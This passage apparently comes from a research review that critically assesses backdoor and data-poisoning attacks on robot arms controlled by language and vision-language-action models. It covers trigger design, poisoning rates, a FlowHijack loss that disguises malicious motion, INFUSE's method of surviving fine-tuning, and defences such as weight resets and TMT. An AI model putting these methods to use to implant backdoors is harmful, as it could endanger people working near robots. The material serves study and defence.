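This model is crude, and the averages match closely partly by luck, because its error for OWLv2 cancels out the others. But it shows that the ASR can exceed the clean success rate without any mistake in scoring. Widespread miscounting also seems unlikely. The robot with MiniGPT-v2 failed more than two thirds of its ordinary tasks, so its ASR would probably have been well above 43% if every trial in which nothing moved had counted as a successful attack.

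Some trials may still be miscounted, because the definition of ASR doesn't include a way to tell a deliberate release from a missed grasp. Wang and colleagues could have measured how often this happens by applying the stagnation criterion to trials with no trigger. If 20% of those trials met it, the attack's real effect would be correspondingly smaller. This control would matter less for the intentional attack, since an arm would rarely carry rubbish to a person in white by accident.

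### How precise the rates are

Both trials are small enough for chance to matter. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which gives a plausible range for the true success rate after $k$ successes in $n$ independent trials. With $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

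The myCobot trials had 15 successes in 20, with a confidence interval of 53% to 89%. The permutation attack with Qwen-vl-max succeeded in 27 of 54 trials, with an interval of 37% to 63%.

These ranges are too narrow because the trials were not independent. Repeating "Put the fruit to the plate" three times with the same arm and finder reveals little about how well the attack would work on a new instruction. If the finder fails to locate the plate once, it will probably fail again.

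In the UR3e trials, the same instructions probably succeeded in every run and the same ones failed. The permutation attack with Qwen-vl-max succeeded on nine instructions in each of the three runs. If each trial had been a separate coin toss, the count would typically have varied by about two between runs. For most of the other rates in the main table, the standard deviation between runs was 0.03 or less, which is about half an instruction.

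In that case, the 54 trials contain little more information than 18 would. The interval for 9 successes in 18 trials is 29% to 71%. The myCobot results cover only four instructions, with ASRs of 60%, 100%, 100% and 40%. Treating those four rates as the sample gives a rough interval of about 27% to 100%, which shows how little four instructions can establish.

The wider ranges are for estimating how often the attack would work on other instructions. For these eighteen instructions alone, on this arm, the repeats do help, and the small differences between runs mean the totals are fairly stable.

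None of the intervals accounts for how the researchers chose the instructions. Ten of the eighteen follow VoxPoser, an earlier system for controlling arms with language models, and Wang and colleagues wrote the other eight. The ten include all four single-object instructions, which the permutation and stagnation attacks cannot affect. Those attacks could therefore affect at most 60% of these ten instructions but all of the other eight. A user who mostly gave single-object instructions, such as "Turn off the light", would be much less exposed to either attack than the averages suggest.

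### Other trials and replications

A limited search up to December 2026 found no other backdoor trial on a physical arm with a modular policy, and no independent replication of either of these. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *AttackVLA* (2025) report trials on physical arms, but with end-to-end policies. The evidence on modular arms therefore comes from one team, which designed the attack, assembled the robots, wrote many of the instructions and reported the scores.

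An exact replication may no longer be possible, because the UR3e's planner, its two best finders and the GPT-4o module were all hosted models, which their providers can change or withdraw. In January 2025, during Wang and colleagues' simulator experiments, GPT-4-turbo stopped planning well enough to keep the robot working. They suspected an update by OpenAI or by the reseller they used for access, and replaced the model with Qwen-vl-max-latest.

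OWLv2, MiniGPT-v2 and the base model for the fine-tuned module are all public, so another laboratory could still obtain them. But these parts performed worst. With either OWLv2 or MiniGPT-v2 as the finder, the fine-tuned module succeeded in at most 8 of 54 trials, so few that a second team could easily get a different rate by chance.

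## Trials on physical arms with end-to-end models

On the UR3e, changing one name before the arm moved redirected it. A VLA model has no such name to change, and it keeps processing images of the scene while the arm moves, so a backdoor has to keep affecting the model's output until the movement is over. Several teams have tested such backdoors on physical arms. Most of their attacks stopped the user's task fairly reliably, but making the arm carry out a different task was harder.

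### A trigger that acts throughout the task

An adversarial patch in the camera's view can interrupt a task that a VLA model is carrying out. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers had a Franka arm, a seven-jointed arm common in laboratories, put a slice of bread in a basket. When they brought a printed patch into view, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. A visual backdoor trigger also reaches the model through camera images, though this attack did not use a backdoor.

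A trigger can therefore take effect or fail at many points during one task. The arm may block the camera's view of it, and a camera on the wrist sees it from a constantly changing angle. If the model stops detecting the trigger partway through the task, it may return to what the user asked for.

However, most recent models predict a short chunk of motion and carry out several steps before using a new image. In the simulator tests by Huang and colleagues, π0 and π0.5 made five movements between images. *SilentDrift* (2026), tested in the LIBERO simulator, describes a backdoor that exploits this gap by adding small errors that build up within each chunk.

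To teach the model a new task, an attacker normally needs someone to demonstrate it with the trigger on the table. Each demonstration records the whole attempt, including the images, joint positions and every movement. Less ambitious attacks can alter existing recordings instead, for example by reversing the movements or changing only the gripper commands. Those edits can make an arm miss or drop something, but they contain no example of it picking up a different object.

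### BackdoorVLA: a chosen task on a Franka arm

*AttackVLA*, published in November 2025, compares nine attacks on VLA models. One of them, BackdoorVLA, is a new targeted attack, meant to make the arm carry out a long sequence of movements that the attacker chose. Its trigger combines an object in the scene with a word in the instruction.

For the physical test, the researchers used a Franka arm and π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. The user's task was to put a blue cup on a plate. The trigger was a blue cube together with the word "magic", and the researchers poisoned 4% of the training data. They trained two backdoored models, one to throw a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish can and the other to put it on the plate.

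On average, the two models completed the attacker's sequence in 50% of triggered trials, and the clean success rate was 60%. *AttackVLA* reports 200 physical trials in total but not how they were divided. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% rate would be about 35% to 65% if it came from 40 trials, and about 43% to 57% if it came from 200.

π0-fast had an average targeted ASR of 48.2% in the simulator, so BackdoorVLA worked about as well on the physical arm. The paper describes its physical results as lower than the simulated ones, which is true when they are compared with the 58.4% average across the three models tested in simulation. The abstract presents that average as if it also covered the physical trials. The similarity between π0-fast's simulated and physical results may be a coincidence, because its ASR ranged from 10% on one LIBERO suite to 82% on another.

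The measured success rate of this kind of attack depends a good deal on the poisoning rate and on how success is scored. In its developers' tests, BackdoorVLA had a 61% success rate against OpenVLA in simulation with 2% of the data poisoned. When Huang and colleagues tested it with 1% poisoned and a different target task, the rate was 10.6%. Their strict rule for placement probably contributed to the lower figure, since many attempts with another model failed only after the arm had let go of the object.

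*AttackVLA* also includes a physical test of an adversarial patch. The user's task failed in 42.5% of trials with the patch, but the backdoored models on the same arm failed 40% of their clean trials. The patch may therefore have had almost no effect, though confirming this would require the failure rate of the untampered model.

### Making the arm let go

Making an arm drop an object is a much simpler goal for an attack than making it carry one somewhere. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA to open the gripper when a trigger appeared, and counted an attack as successful only if the gripper opened within a twentieth of a second. In the simulator, the attack succeeded in 98.7% to 99.8% of cases with only 0.31% of the demonstrations poisoned.

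Their abstract is more cautious about a physical test with π0-fast on a Franka arm, claiming only "non-trivial attack efficacy". *AttackVLA* tests three attacks on hardware, including TabVLA, an early version of the same attack. With a visual trigger, TabVLA's ASR for π0-fast was 94% in the simulator but 20% on the arm.

One likely cause is the trigger's position. In simulation the trigger was a red dot drawn onto the image, but on the arm it was a blue cube, which shifts in the image whenever the camera moves relative to it. Xu and colleagues found in simulation that the attack tolerated changes in the trigger's appearance but weakened sharply when they moved the trigger to positions absent from the training data.

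The scoring may also have lowered TabVLA's measured success rate. *AttackVLA* counts the attack as successful only when the arm stays still throughout the trial. One of its pictures shows the arm releasing the chicken halfway, which the attack was meant to cause but which might not count as a success under that definition.

Zhang and colleagues got much better results with a similar target. They used two industrial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, to sort coloured screws and put workshop items on a tray. Their model turns camera images into movements but takes no language instruction. They poisoned five demonstrations, a tenth of the data, by placing an ordinary workshop object at the edge of the scene and changing the part of the movement where the arm lifts something. The attack was meant to make the arm drop a black screw in one task and some blue solder wire in the other when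 the object was present.

The backdoored model carried out the attack in 36 of 40 triggered runs and completed the user's task in 37 of 40 clean ones. At most three clean runs can have failed because of an accidental drop, so such drops cannot explain the result. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is 77% to 96%. There was no matching simulator test.

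The difference from TabVLA is probably partly due to the set-up. The FANUC and xArm policies each did a narrow task very reliably, and the trigger was in view of a camera above the workspace. These conditions are ordinary in a factory, so the higher figure may be more relevant there.

### FlowHijack: a missed grasp that looks natural

In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the malicious movement itself hard to recognise. Their attacker, like the one in *BadVLA*, has full access to the model and controls its further training. The target is π0, which produces each chunk of motion by flow matching. It starts from random numbers $\varepsilon$ and gradually changes them into a usable movement $A$. A time variable $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 during this process, and the network learns which direction to take at each point. For a normal movement, the correct direction is $A-\varepsilon$.

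For scenes containing the trigger, the attacker trains the network towards a different movement $A^*$, but only in the early part of the process:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\in[0,\,0.4]}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^\tau, o^+, \tau) - (A^*-\varepsilon)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $o^+$ is what the robot observes when the trigger is present, $A^\tau=(1-\tau)\varepsilon+\tau A^*$ is the partly formed movement, and $v_\theta$ is the direction the network outputs. The early steps determine roughly where the arm will go and the later ones refine the motion, so attacking only the early steps is meant to misdirect the arm while keeping the motion smooth. In the simulator, restricting the attack to $\tau$ below 0.1 gave an ASR of 24%, while a limit of 0.4 gave 100% on the same tasks.

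In the subtler of two versions, $A^*$ is the correct movement plus a small constant offset. The arm sets off towards the right object and misses it. The other version sends the arm to a fixed pose. A further term in the training loss keeps the speed of the motion normal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mimic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big|\,\|v_\theta(A^\tau,o^+)\|_2-\|v_\theta(A^\tau,o)\|_2\Big|$$

This compares the size of the network's output for the same scene with the trigger, $o^+$, and without it, $o$. It does not compare direction, so the arm can go to the wrong place as long as it moves at about its usual speed.

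In a simulated task with a bowl and a plate, the offset attack without this term produced jerky motion, with speed peaks about three times as high as normal. With the term, the speed closely followed the normal curve. The plotted speeds, 6 to 7 metres per second for an untampered arm, are too high to be real for this task, so only their ratio is informative. The term had almost no effect on the ASR.

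Checking where the arm finishes also did little against the offset attack. Rejecting movements that ended more than 10 centimetres from the target cut the fixed-pose attack's success rate from 100% to 18%, but the offset attack still succeeded 82% of the time.

*FlowHijack* uses ordinary features of a room as triggers. Some are object states, such as an open drawer, a separated pen cap or a covered cup. Others are background features, such as a white bag or a person wearing a watch. Here the ASR is the share of triggered episodes in which the user's task fails. In LIBERO, the offset attack averaged about 82% with object states and 89% with background features. BadVLA's method, adapted to π0, reached only 39% with object states. An upside-down cup activated *FlowHijack*'s backdoor in nearly every episode, but only about 10% of episodes failed when the same cup was upright or on its side.

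There is much less evidence from physical arms than from simulators. An and colleagues set up ten tasks for a Franka arm at a desk and a kitchen counter, with ten demonstrations per task. They report that the backdoored models did well on normal tasks and "consistently fail" with the trigger present, but they describe only two cases and give no success counts. In one, a white bag in the background made the arm stop short of an ink bottle. In the other, the arm closed its gripper beside a bowl and missed it because a nearby cup had its lid on.

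Counts are particularly important here because the attack imitates an ordinary mistake. An arm that has learned a task from ten demonstrations will sometimes miss a bowl without any attack, so a reader can't tell from a picture of one miss whether the backdoor caused it. The two cases show what the attack looks like on hardware, but they don't give a rate to compare with the simulator's.

### One poisoned episode among 320 clean ones

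Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, asked how little poisoned data an attacker would need to disable a robot arm. They used SmolVLA to control an SO-101, a low-cost arm that hobbyists can build. The arm had to pick up a blue Lego brick and place it on a black square within 30 seconds. The trigger was the name of a *Harry Potter* spell, preceded by an exclamation mark, in the instruction.

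The researchers made the poisoned episodes without recording anything new. They took a clean episode, repeated its first image for the full length, added the trigger word to the instruction and replaced every movement with one fixed pose. They then trained three models, each on 320 clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones.

Each of the three models made 120 attempts on the arm. In 30 of them the instruction had no trigger word, and in the other 90 the word came at the beginning, middle or end. When the word was absent, each model completed about half of the tasks.

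| Poisoned episodes in training | Success with the trigger word | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 90 |
| 1 | 6.7% | 90 |
| 3 | 0% | 90 |

With one poisoned episode, the trigger word cut success from about 50% to 6.7%. The poison caused only part of this drop, because the strange word alone reduced success to 27.8% in a model with no backdoor (first row). A fair comparison uses the trigger word with both models. The model with no backdoor succeeded 25 times in 90 and the poisoned model 6 times in 90, a relative drop of 76%. This is still a large effect, and the 95% intervals, 20% to 38% and 3% to 14%, do not overlap.

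The exact size is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers trained only one model for each amount of poison, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. The single poisoned episode may also have been unusually good or bad for the attacker.

One poisoned episode was enough to make the task fail, but probably not enough to teach the model the attacker's pose. Bühler and Schutera compared the models' predictions with the correct movements in 80 recorded episodes, on a scale where 1 was the closest match in the study and 0 the worst. The model trained with one poisoned episode scored 0.94 both with and without the trigger word. Its movements were still roughly right, but no longer precise enough to place the brick. With three poisoned episodes, the score fell to 0.17 and the arm locked into a fixed position.

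Users of the robot software LeRobot have contributed a collection of about 22,900 episodes. Three episodes in 323 is just under 1%, and 1% of that collection would be about 230 episodes. It is unknown whether an attacker would need that many. The number needed might stay nearly constant as the dataset grows, as earlier work found for language models, or the many different tasks in a large collection might dilute the effect.

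### Words and objects as triggers

The main difficulty of physical attacks is that a visual trigger looks different to the model as the light and camera angle change. A trigger word avoids this problem, but the attack only works if someone puts the word in the user's instruction.

Findings conflict on how well words work as triggers. An and colleagues chose visual triggers because text seemed to have little effect on π0. Adding "with cup" to the end of an instruction made no difference, and the model still put a bowl on a plate when they deleted the word "bowl". But both tests were small and used an untampered model, and a model trained to react to a word might behave differently. Xu and colleagues also found text triggers unreliable when they poisoned very little data. When they moved from one LIBERO suite to another, a text trigger worked in 0.7% of cases, compared with more than 96% for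 triggers that included an image.

Unlike *DropVLA*, *AttackVLA* found the word more effective than the object as a trigger. Averaged over three simulated models, BackdoorVLA succeeded 67% of the time with the word alone, 46% with the object alone and 58% with both. *AttackVLA* used a poisoning rate of 4%, over ten times that in *DropVLA*, which may explain part of the disagreement. The SO-101 results suggest that SmolVLA, at least, is quite responsive to unusual words.

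BackdoorVLA achieved 50% on the Franka arm, but the arm may have been responding mostly to the trigger word. Every triggered trial included both the cube and the word, and for π0-fast in the simulator, the word alone had worked better than the combination. TabVLA's 20% on the same arm came from a blue cube alone, but its different target and scoring prevent a direct comparison. The industrial arms provide better evidence for object triggers, as does the AgileX PiPER, on which Huang and colleagues used a blue cup and left the instruction unchanged.

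### The starting pose as a trigger

An attacker can also trigger a backdoor without using the camera. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly unusual starting position of the arm's joints as the trigger. In the paper's scenario, a maintenance technician sets this position during routine calibration. The attack is untargeted. In the 10% of demonstrations that were poisoned, the arm starts in the trigger pose and every movement has its sign reversed, so the arm moves away from where it should go.

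The experiments tested five models, including SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA, on an SO-101 arm. There were five tasks, such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg, with 100 trials per task. The attack success rate, defined as the share of triggered episodes in which the attack makes the task fail, ranged from 89.5% to 98.3% and averaged 94%. Average task success without the trigger fell only from 91% to 89%.

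For comparison, the team adapted two visual-trigger attacks to the same arm and models. The table gives averages over the five models, and its simulator column covers LIBERO's three suites of shorter tasks.

| Attack | ASR on the SO-101 | ASR in LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pose | 94% | 86% |
| BadVLA | 67% | 86% |
| TrojanRobot, adapted to end-to-end models | 56% | 85% |

All three attacks did about equally well in the simulator, but the two with visual triggers lost 19 and 28 points on the arm. Guo and colleagues attribute the drops to changes in light, viewpoint and background, which do not affect a joint reading. Their explanation is plausible, and the experiment is one of the few direct comparisons of trigger types on hardware.

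However, most of the starting-pose attack's lead over BadVLA might come from a target movement that is easier to learn. When the researchers trained SmolVLA to copy random movements instead of reversed ones, the attack's average ASR fell from about 90% to 71%, compared with BadVLA's average of 65% with the same model and arm.

It is also unclear what the ASR counts. On LIBERO's long tasks, one model with the TrojanRobot backdoor completed 42% of clean episodes and had an ASR of 24.5%. If the ASR were the share of triggered episodes that failed, this robot would have failed 58% of the time without the trigger and less than half as often with it. The researchers must have counted something narrower, perhaps only failures that they attributed to the attack. The physical results may depend on the same judgement, so small differences between these rates mean little.

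### The same trials scored both ways

Huang and colleagues scored each triggered trial on the PiPER arm for both targeted and untargeted success, which allows the clearest comparison of the two. The arm failed the user's task in 72 trials. In 46 of these, it completed the attacker's task, which required placing the cup without having grasped the user's objects. In the other 26, it did neither task.

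The difference between stopping the user's task and completing the attacker's is clearest in the second task, putting a toy apple in a bowl. The user's task failed in all 20 triggered trials, but the arm completed the attacker's task in only 8. Counting only the user's failed tasks would give an attack success rate of 100% rather than 40%.

A normalised ASR allows for the policy's ordinary failures. The user's task succeeded in 48 trials without the trigger and 8 with it, so the simple version in *SilentDrift* gives

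$$\frac{48-8}{48} = 83\%$$

This is lower than the uncorrected 90%, but well above the 57.5% for the attacker's own task. In the simulator, the two uncorrected rates for π0.5 were much closer, at 89.1% and 80.3%. A simulated arm that abandoned the user's task usually finished the attacker's, but the physical arm often failed to.

The next table compares the main physical results. The first four rows count occurrences of a behaviour the attacker chose, and the last three count any failure of the user's task.

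| Study | Arm | What counts as success | ASR | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | FANUC and xArm | Drops a chosen object | 90% | 93% |
| Huang and colleagues | PiPER | Puts the cup on the plate | 57.5% | 60% |
| *AttackVLA*, BackdoorVLA | Franka | Moves the chicken as chosen | 50% | 60% |
| *AttackVLA*, TabVLA | Franka | Stays still | 20% | – |
| Guo and colleagues | SO-101 | User's task fails | 94% | 89% |
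| Bühler and Schutera, one poisoned episode | SO-101 | User's task fails | 93% | About 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | PiPER | User's task fails | 90% | 60% |

The industrial arms are the exception among the targeted results, and their target, dropping a screw, was the easiest. The arm only has to follow the user's task until it lifts the screw, then open its gripper. To move a cup to a plate, an arm has to leave the user's task, find the cup, grip it, carry it and release it in the right place, and the attack fails if any of these steps goes wrong. The industrial arms were also much more reliable at their ordinary work, so it is unclear from the table how much of the 90% came from the simple target and how much from the better robot.

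## Whether backdoors survive retraining and changes in use

In most of the physical trials so far, the arm ran exactly the model or module that the attacker had prepared. But customers often train a downloaded model further on their own tasks, and they may prune it or reset some of its weights. The provider of a hosted model may update or withdraw it. When a paper describes a backdoor as persistent, this may mean that the backdoor survives one of these changes, or that it keeps control of the arm until the end of a long task. Evidence that a backdoor persists in one of these ways is poor evidence that it persists in the others.

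### Retraining on clean data

A user who fine-tunes a poisoned model on clean data starts from the attacker's weights and minimises only the first term of the backdoor objective, the loss on clean inputs. Because the user's data contain no trigger, this loss does not penalise the model's response to one. The backdoor fades only if fine-tuning happens to change the weights it depends on.

Huang and colleagues measured this for their attack with 1% of the data poisoned, using OpenVLA-OFT on the LIBERO-Spatial suite. Each rate comes from 500 simulated episodes.

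| Clean fine-tuning | Attacker's task completed, with trigger | User's task completed, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 90.2% |

The backdoor lost nine points over the first thousand training steps, while ordinary performance barely changed. Each lost about four points over the next four thousand steps, so by then the training was damaging the robot's general skill as much as the backdoor. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the total loss to this general damage.

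The test was not repeated on the physical arm, but it is still useful evidence because it measures how often the arm completes the attacker's chosen task. Most tests of persistence measure only how often the arm fails the user's task.

### INFUSE: a backdoor in the parts that barely change

Users usually fine-tune a model to teach it new tasks, which may change its weights more than further training on old tasks would. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents INFUSE, an attack designed for this situation. The attacker poisons a base model before publishing it and has no access to the user's data or training afterwards.

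The attacker first fine-tunes a clean copy of the model on several sets of tasks and measures how much each part changes. There are three measurements for each part $i$. $D_i$ is the average change in its weights. $F_i$ is the same average, but gives more weight to changes that strongly affect the loss. $A_i$ measures how far the part's outputs change when its inputs stay the same. After putting all three on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker averages them:

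$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\hat D_i + \hat F_i + \hat A_i\big)$$

A low score means fine-tuning hardly affects the part. The attacker selects parts in order, starting with the lowest score and stopping before their combined share of the total change exceeds a set limit.

In OpenVLA-OFT, the vision network, the language model, and the projector that connects them were the stable parts. Their weights changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head, which outputs the movements, and of the small network that takes in the joint readings. The attacker then freezes the unstable parts and trains only the stable ones, using a mix of clean demonstrations and poisoned ones that pair a trigger, such as a blue mug, with a malicious movement.

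The stable parts make up most of the network, since the language model alone holds most of OpenVLA's roughly seven billion weights. In practice, the attacker trains nearly the whole network but not the last step before the motors.

In the simulator tests, Zhou, Wei and colleagues implanted the backdoor using LIBERO-90, a set of ninety tasks, and then fine-tuned on each of the four usual LIBERO suites, as a user would. They also attacked π0.5 and SpatialVLA, and ran a retrained OpenVLA-OFT on a Franka arm. The table gives the average normalised attack success rate (ASR) after clean fine-tuning. ASR measures the relative fall in task success under the trigger.

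| Model and test | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Franka arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

This comparison puts BadVLA at a disadvantage, because *BadVLA* assumes an attacker who controls the customer's training, and here the attacker loses control before that training begins. Most of BadVLA's effect disappeared under this condition, but the same condition arises when a customer retrains a downloaded model.

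In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced INFUSE's persistence in simulation while testing their own defence. After fine-tuning on clean data, their poisoned models completed 93% to 98% of tasks without the trigger and none with it, in 500 triggered episodes on each of the four LIBERO suites. On the two suites where they also report results from before fine-tuning, the success rate with the trigger was already zero.

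The tests do not fully support the claim that INFUSE survives "arbitrary" fine-tuning. Zhou, Wei and colleagues chose the stable parts by measuring changes on the same four suites and real-arm recordings that they later used to test persistence. The pattern probably holds for other tasks too, but a user who deliberately trained the vision and language parts harder might get a different result. The defence tests do not cover that case.

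### What the ablation shows

To check that the choice of parts mattered, Zhou, Wei and colleagues also put the backdoor into the whole model and into the unstable parts alone. After clean fine-tuning on LIBERO, the average ASRs were:

| Parts the attacker trained | ASR |
|---|---|
| Stable parts only (INFUSE) | 95.3% |
| Whole model | 42.2% |
| Unstable parts only | 10.8% |

The gap between the first two rows is surprising, because training the whole model also trains the stable parts. One explanation is that when the action head can change, the network learns much of the malicious behaviour there, and the user's fine-tuning then overwrites it. Freezing the head forces the backdoor into earlier parts.

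Even the 10.8% is too high, because the ASR formula counts general damage from the poisoning as a successful attack. It compares the success rate with the trigger to that of an untampered model. On LIBERO-Object, the untampered model completed 96.6% of tasks, while the model with the backdoor in its unstable parts completed 76.0% without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger did no harm, yet the formula gives an ASR of 15.3%. The second factor in the formula reduces this error but does not remove it.

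INFUSE itself did little such damage, but fine-tuning did change its effect. In one plotted example, the arm's path under the trigger moved partly back towards the normal one after the user's fine-tuning, but not far enough for the task to succeed. A success rate that records only whether the task failed cannot show this partial recovery, which might matter a good deal to an attacker who wanted a particular movement.

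*ATAAT* (2026) proposes a related approach, hiding the backdoor in individual weights that lie dormant during ordinary tasks. Training on clean data should barely update these weights, so the backdoor should survive. This is plausible, but the paper's discussion of it gives no measured rate. Dormant weights might also be vulnerable to pruning, which often removes units that stay inactive on clean data.

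### A 79.8% attack on an arm that usually fails

The Franka trials are the main evidence that a backdoor can survive retraining on hardware. The arm's three tasks were knocking over an object, covering one with a towel, and picking one up and putting it in a box. The table compares the retrained INFUSE model with an untampered one.

| Task | Untampered, no trigger | Untampered, trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger | Drop in points | Normalised ASR |
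|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock over | 46% | 45% | 44% | 8% | 36 | 78.6% |
| Cover with towel | 24% | 24% | 23% | 6% | 17 | 71.9% |
| Pick into box | 18% | 18% | 18% | 2% | 16 | 88.9% |
| Average | 29.3% | 29.0% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 23 | 79.8% |

For the first task, the calculation is

$$\left(1-\frac{8}{45}\right)\times\frac{44}{46} = 0.822\times 0.957 = 78.6\%$$

The three attack success rates average 79.8%, but this is not the share of trials in which the trigger changed the outcome. The arm failed 72% of the time without the trigger and 95% of the time with it, so the trigger lowered task success by an average of 23 percentage points.

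Dividing by a small baseline also distorts comparisons between tasks. Picking an object into the box had the smallest drop of the three tasks but the highest ASR. The distortion is even greater in BadVLA's results on the same arm, where an 11-point drop in knocking over (from 43% to 32%) gives an ASR of 27.0%, while a 10-point drop in picking (from 17% to 7%) gives 57.7%.

The normalised rate is useful because it measures the share of the robot's successes that the trigger destroys. The raw drop alone would understate INFUSE's effect, since an arm that succeeds only 28% of the time can lose at most 28 points. However, the normalised rate makes the hardware result look closer to the simulated one than it is. In simulation on LIBERO, OpenVLA's average success fell by 92 points, from 95% to 3%.

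Because the baseline is low, the trials also cannot show how strong the surviving backdoor was. A policy that barely manages a task may fail after a slight disturbance, so a badly weakened backdoor could still produce a high ASR on this arm and a much lower one on a dependable arm. The mug's presence alone does not explain the failures, because the untampered model did almost as well with the mug in view as without it.

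The Franka results also don't show how often the arm made the malicious movement from the poisoned demonstrations. They include only failures of the user's task, which were common anyway. Counting the malicious movement would have been much more informative, because even an arm that fails seven ordinary trials in ten would seldom make that specific movement by chance.

The paper's main text gives no trial counts. Every rate in the Franka table is a whole percentage and several are odd numbers, which would fit 100 trials for each task and condition. If so, INFUSE's arm succeeded in 85 of 300 trials without the trigger and 16 of 300 with it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The individual ASRs would still be imprecise. One more successful trial with the trigger would have lowered the ASR by 5.6 points in the picking task and by about 2 points in the knocking-over task. A rough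 95% range for the picking task's ASR of 88.9% is 53% to 97%.

The paper also reports no rate for the arm before the user's fine-tuning, so the trials do not show how much of the backdoor that training removed. The poisoned demonstrations seem to have come from simulated scenes, and the paper describes the results as a successful transfer from simulation to reality. If the attacker used no recordings of the physical arm, this may be the paper's most worrying result, because the attacker would not need to know anything about the customer's workplace.

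Fu and colleagues tested BadVLA's method on a more reliable robot. They used it to poison π0.5 on a six-jointed Piper X arm, with a purple block as the trigger and no clean fine-tuning afterwards. In a block-stacking task, the arm succeeded in 28 of 30 trials without the trigger and 1 of 30 with it, a drop of 90 percentage points. In a second task, collecting imitation strawberries, successes fell from 17 to 1. The model and tasks differ from those on the Franka, but the results suggest that retraining weakened BadVLA there more than the move to hardware did.

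### Pruning and resetting weights

Someone who suspects a backdoor can edit the weights instead of retraining them, for example by resetting the parts that have changed most from a reference model. When Zhou, Wei and colleagues reset 20% of INFUSE's modules, the ASR fell only from 95.3% to 90.4%, while the clean success rate stayed at 93%. Heavy image compression lowered the ASR to 87.5%, and adding camera noise lowered it to 91.5%.

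Fu and colleagues got a very different result. With 20% of the modules reset, their average ASR for INFUSE was 60.1%, and it varied widely between suites:

| LIBERO suite | Success with trigger, before reset | Success with trigger, after reset |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0% | 77.2% |
| Object | 0% | 61.4% |
| Goal | 0% | 1.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 0% | 15.0% |

The recovery from 0% to 77% might be due to the choice of reference model. The two teams' slightly different definitions of the ASR cannot explain it. Fu and colleagues ranked the modules by their distance from a clean base model. A comparison with the poisoned model that the user downloaded would show only the user's own changes, most of which are in parts that INFUSE does not modify. Zhou, Wei and colleagues do not say in their main description which reference model they used.

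This matters in practice because the published model is the poisoned one, so a victim of INFUSE probably has no clean version to compare it against. If a clean earlier version were available, starting from it would be safer than repairing the published model.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues suggest that defenders look for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This is less promising because they also found that the same modules barely change in a clean model.

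Resetting weights had almost no effect on BadVLA, whose average ASR stayed at 99.9% in the tests by Fu and colleagues. It was the harder of the two attacks to remove this way, even though clean fine-tuning mostly removed it in a different study.

Pruning, which deletes suspicious units from the network, impaired the robot without clearly removing the backdoor. In a complete run with INFUSE on LIBERO-Spatial, the pruned robot failed all 500 tasks without the trigger and all 500 with it. The ASR for this run is meaningless because the robot failed every task even without the trigger. In a shorter run on LIBERO-Object, the pruned robot completed 77 of 179 ordinary tasks and none of 149 triggered ones, so pruning had destroyed more than half of its skill and left the backdoor working.

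Wang and colleagues ran a weaker test on TrojanRobot's fine-tuned perception module. Further fine-tuning lowered the module's accuracy on triggered images from 31.5% to 26.7%, and pruning lowered it to 25.9%. The module kept more than four fifths of that accuracy in both cases, but the accuracy was low to begin with. If the rates come from the same 54 cases as the photograph tests, pruning removed three of the 17 successes, which could easily be chance.

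Such a test also assumes that the customer knows the module is there and can train it. In a modular policy, someone could retrain the object finder or replace the planner without changing any weights in the module between them. Neither treatment was possible for the stronger version of the attack, because GPT-4o's weights are on OpenAI's servers.

### Removal when the trigger is known

Retraining becomes much more effective when the data include the trigger. *TMT*, whose main subject is a run-time detector, also describes a way to train a backdoor out of a VLA model. It uses pairs of simulated scenes that are identical except that one contains the trigger. The backdoored model $\pi$ chooses its movements from the clean scene $o$, and the simulator carries them out in both. A copy of the model, $\pi_\psi$, then learns to make the same movements in the triggered scene $\tilde o$, given the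 same instruction $u$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\|^2+\|\pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\|^2\Big]$$

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second directly penalises the backdoor. This requires no clean model, because the backdoored model still behaves correctly when the trigger is absent.

In a preliminary test on LIBERO-10, this training almost completely restored performance on the user's task. With the trigger in view, success rose from 0% to 92.2% for BadVLA, from 0.4% to 94.8% for GoBA and from 0% to 95.5% for DropVLA. Without the trigger, success changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

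The defender has to know the trigger to make the second scene, so this repair works only on a backdoor that someone has already found. It would also be harder with real arms, because two tables never stay identical while two robots repeat the same movements. *TMT* did not test the repair on INFUSE, but it might well work there, because the second term acts on whichever weights produce the triggered behaviour, including those that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes.

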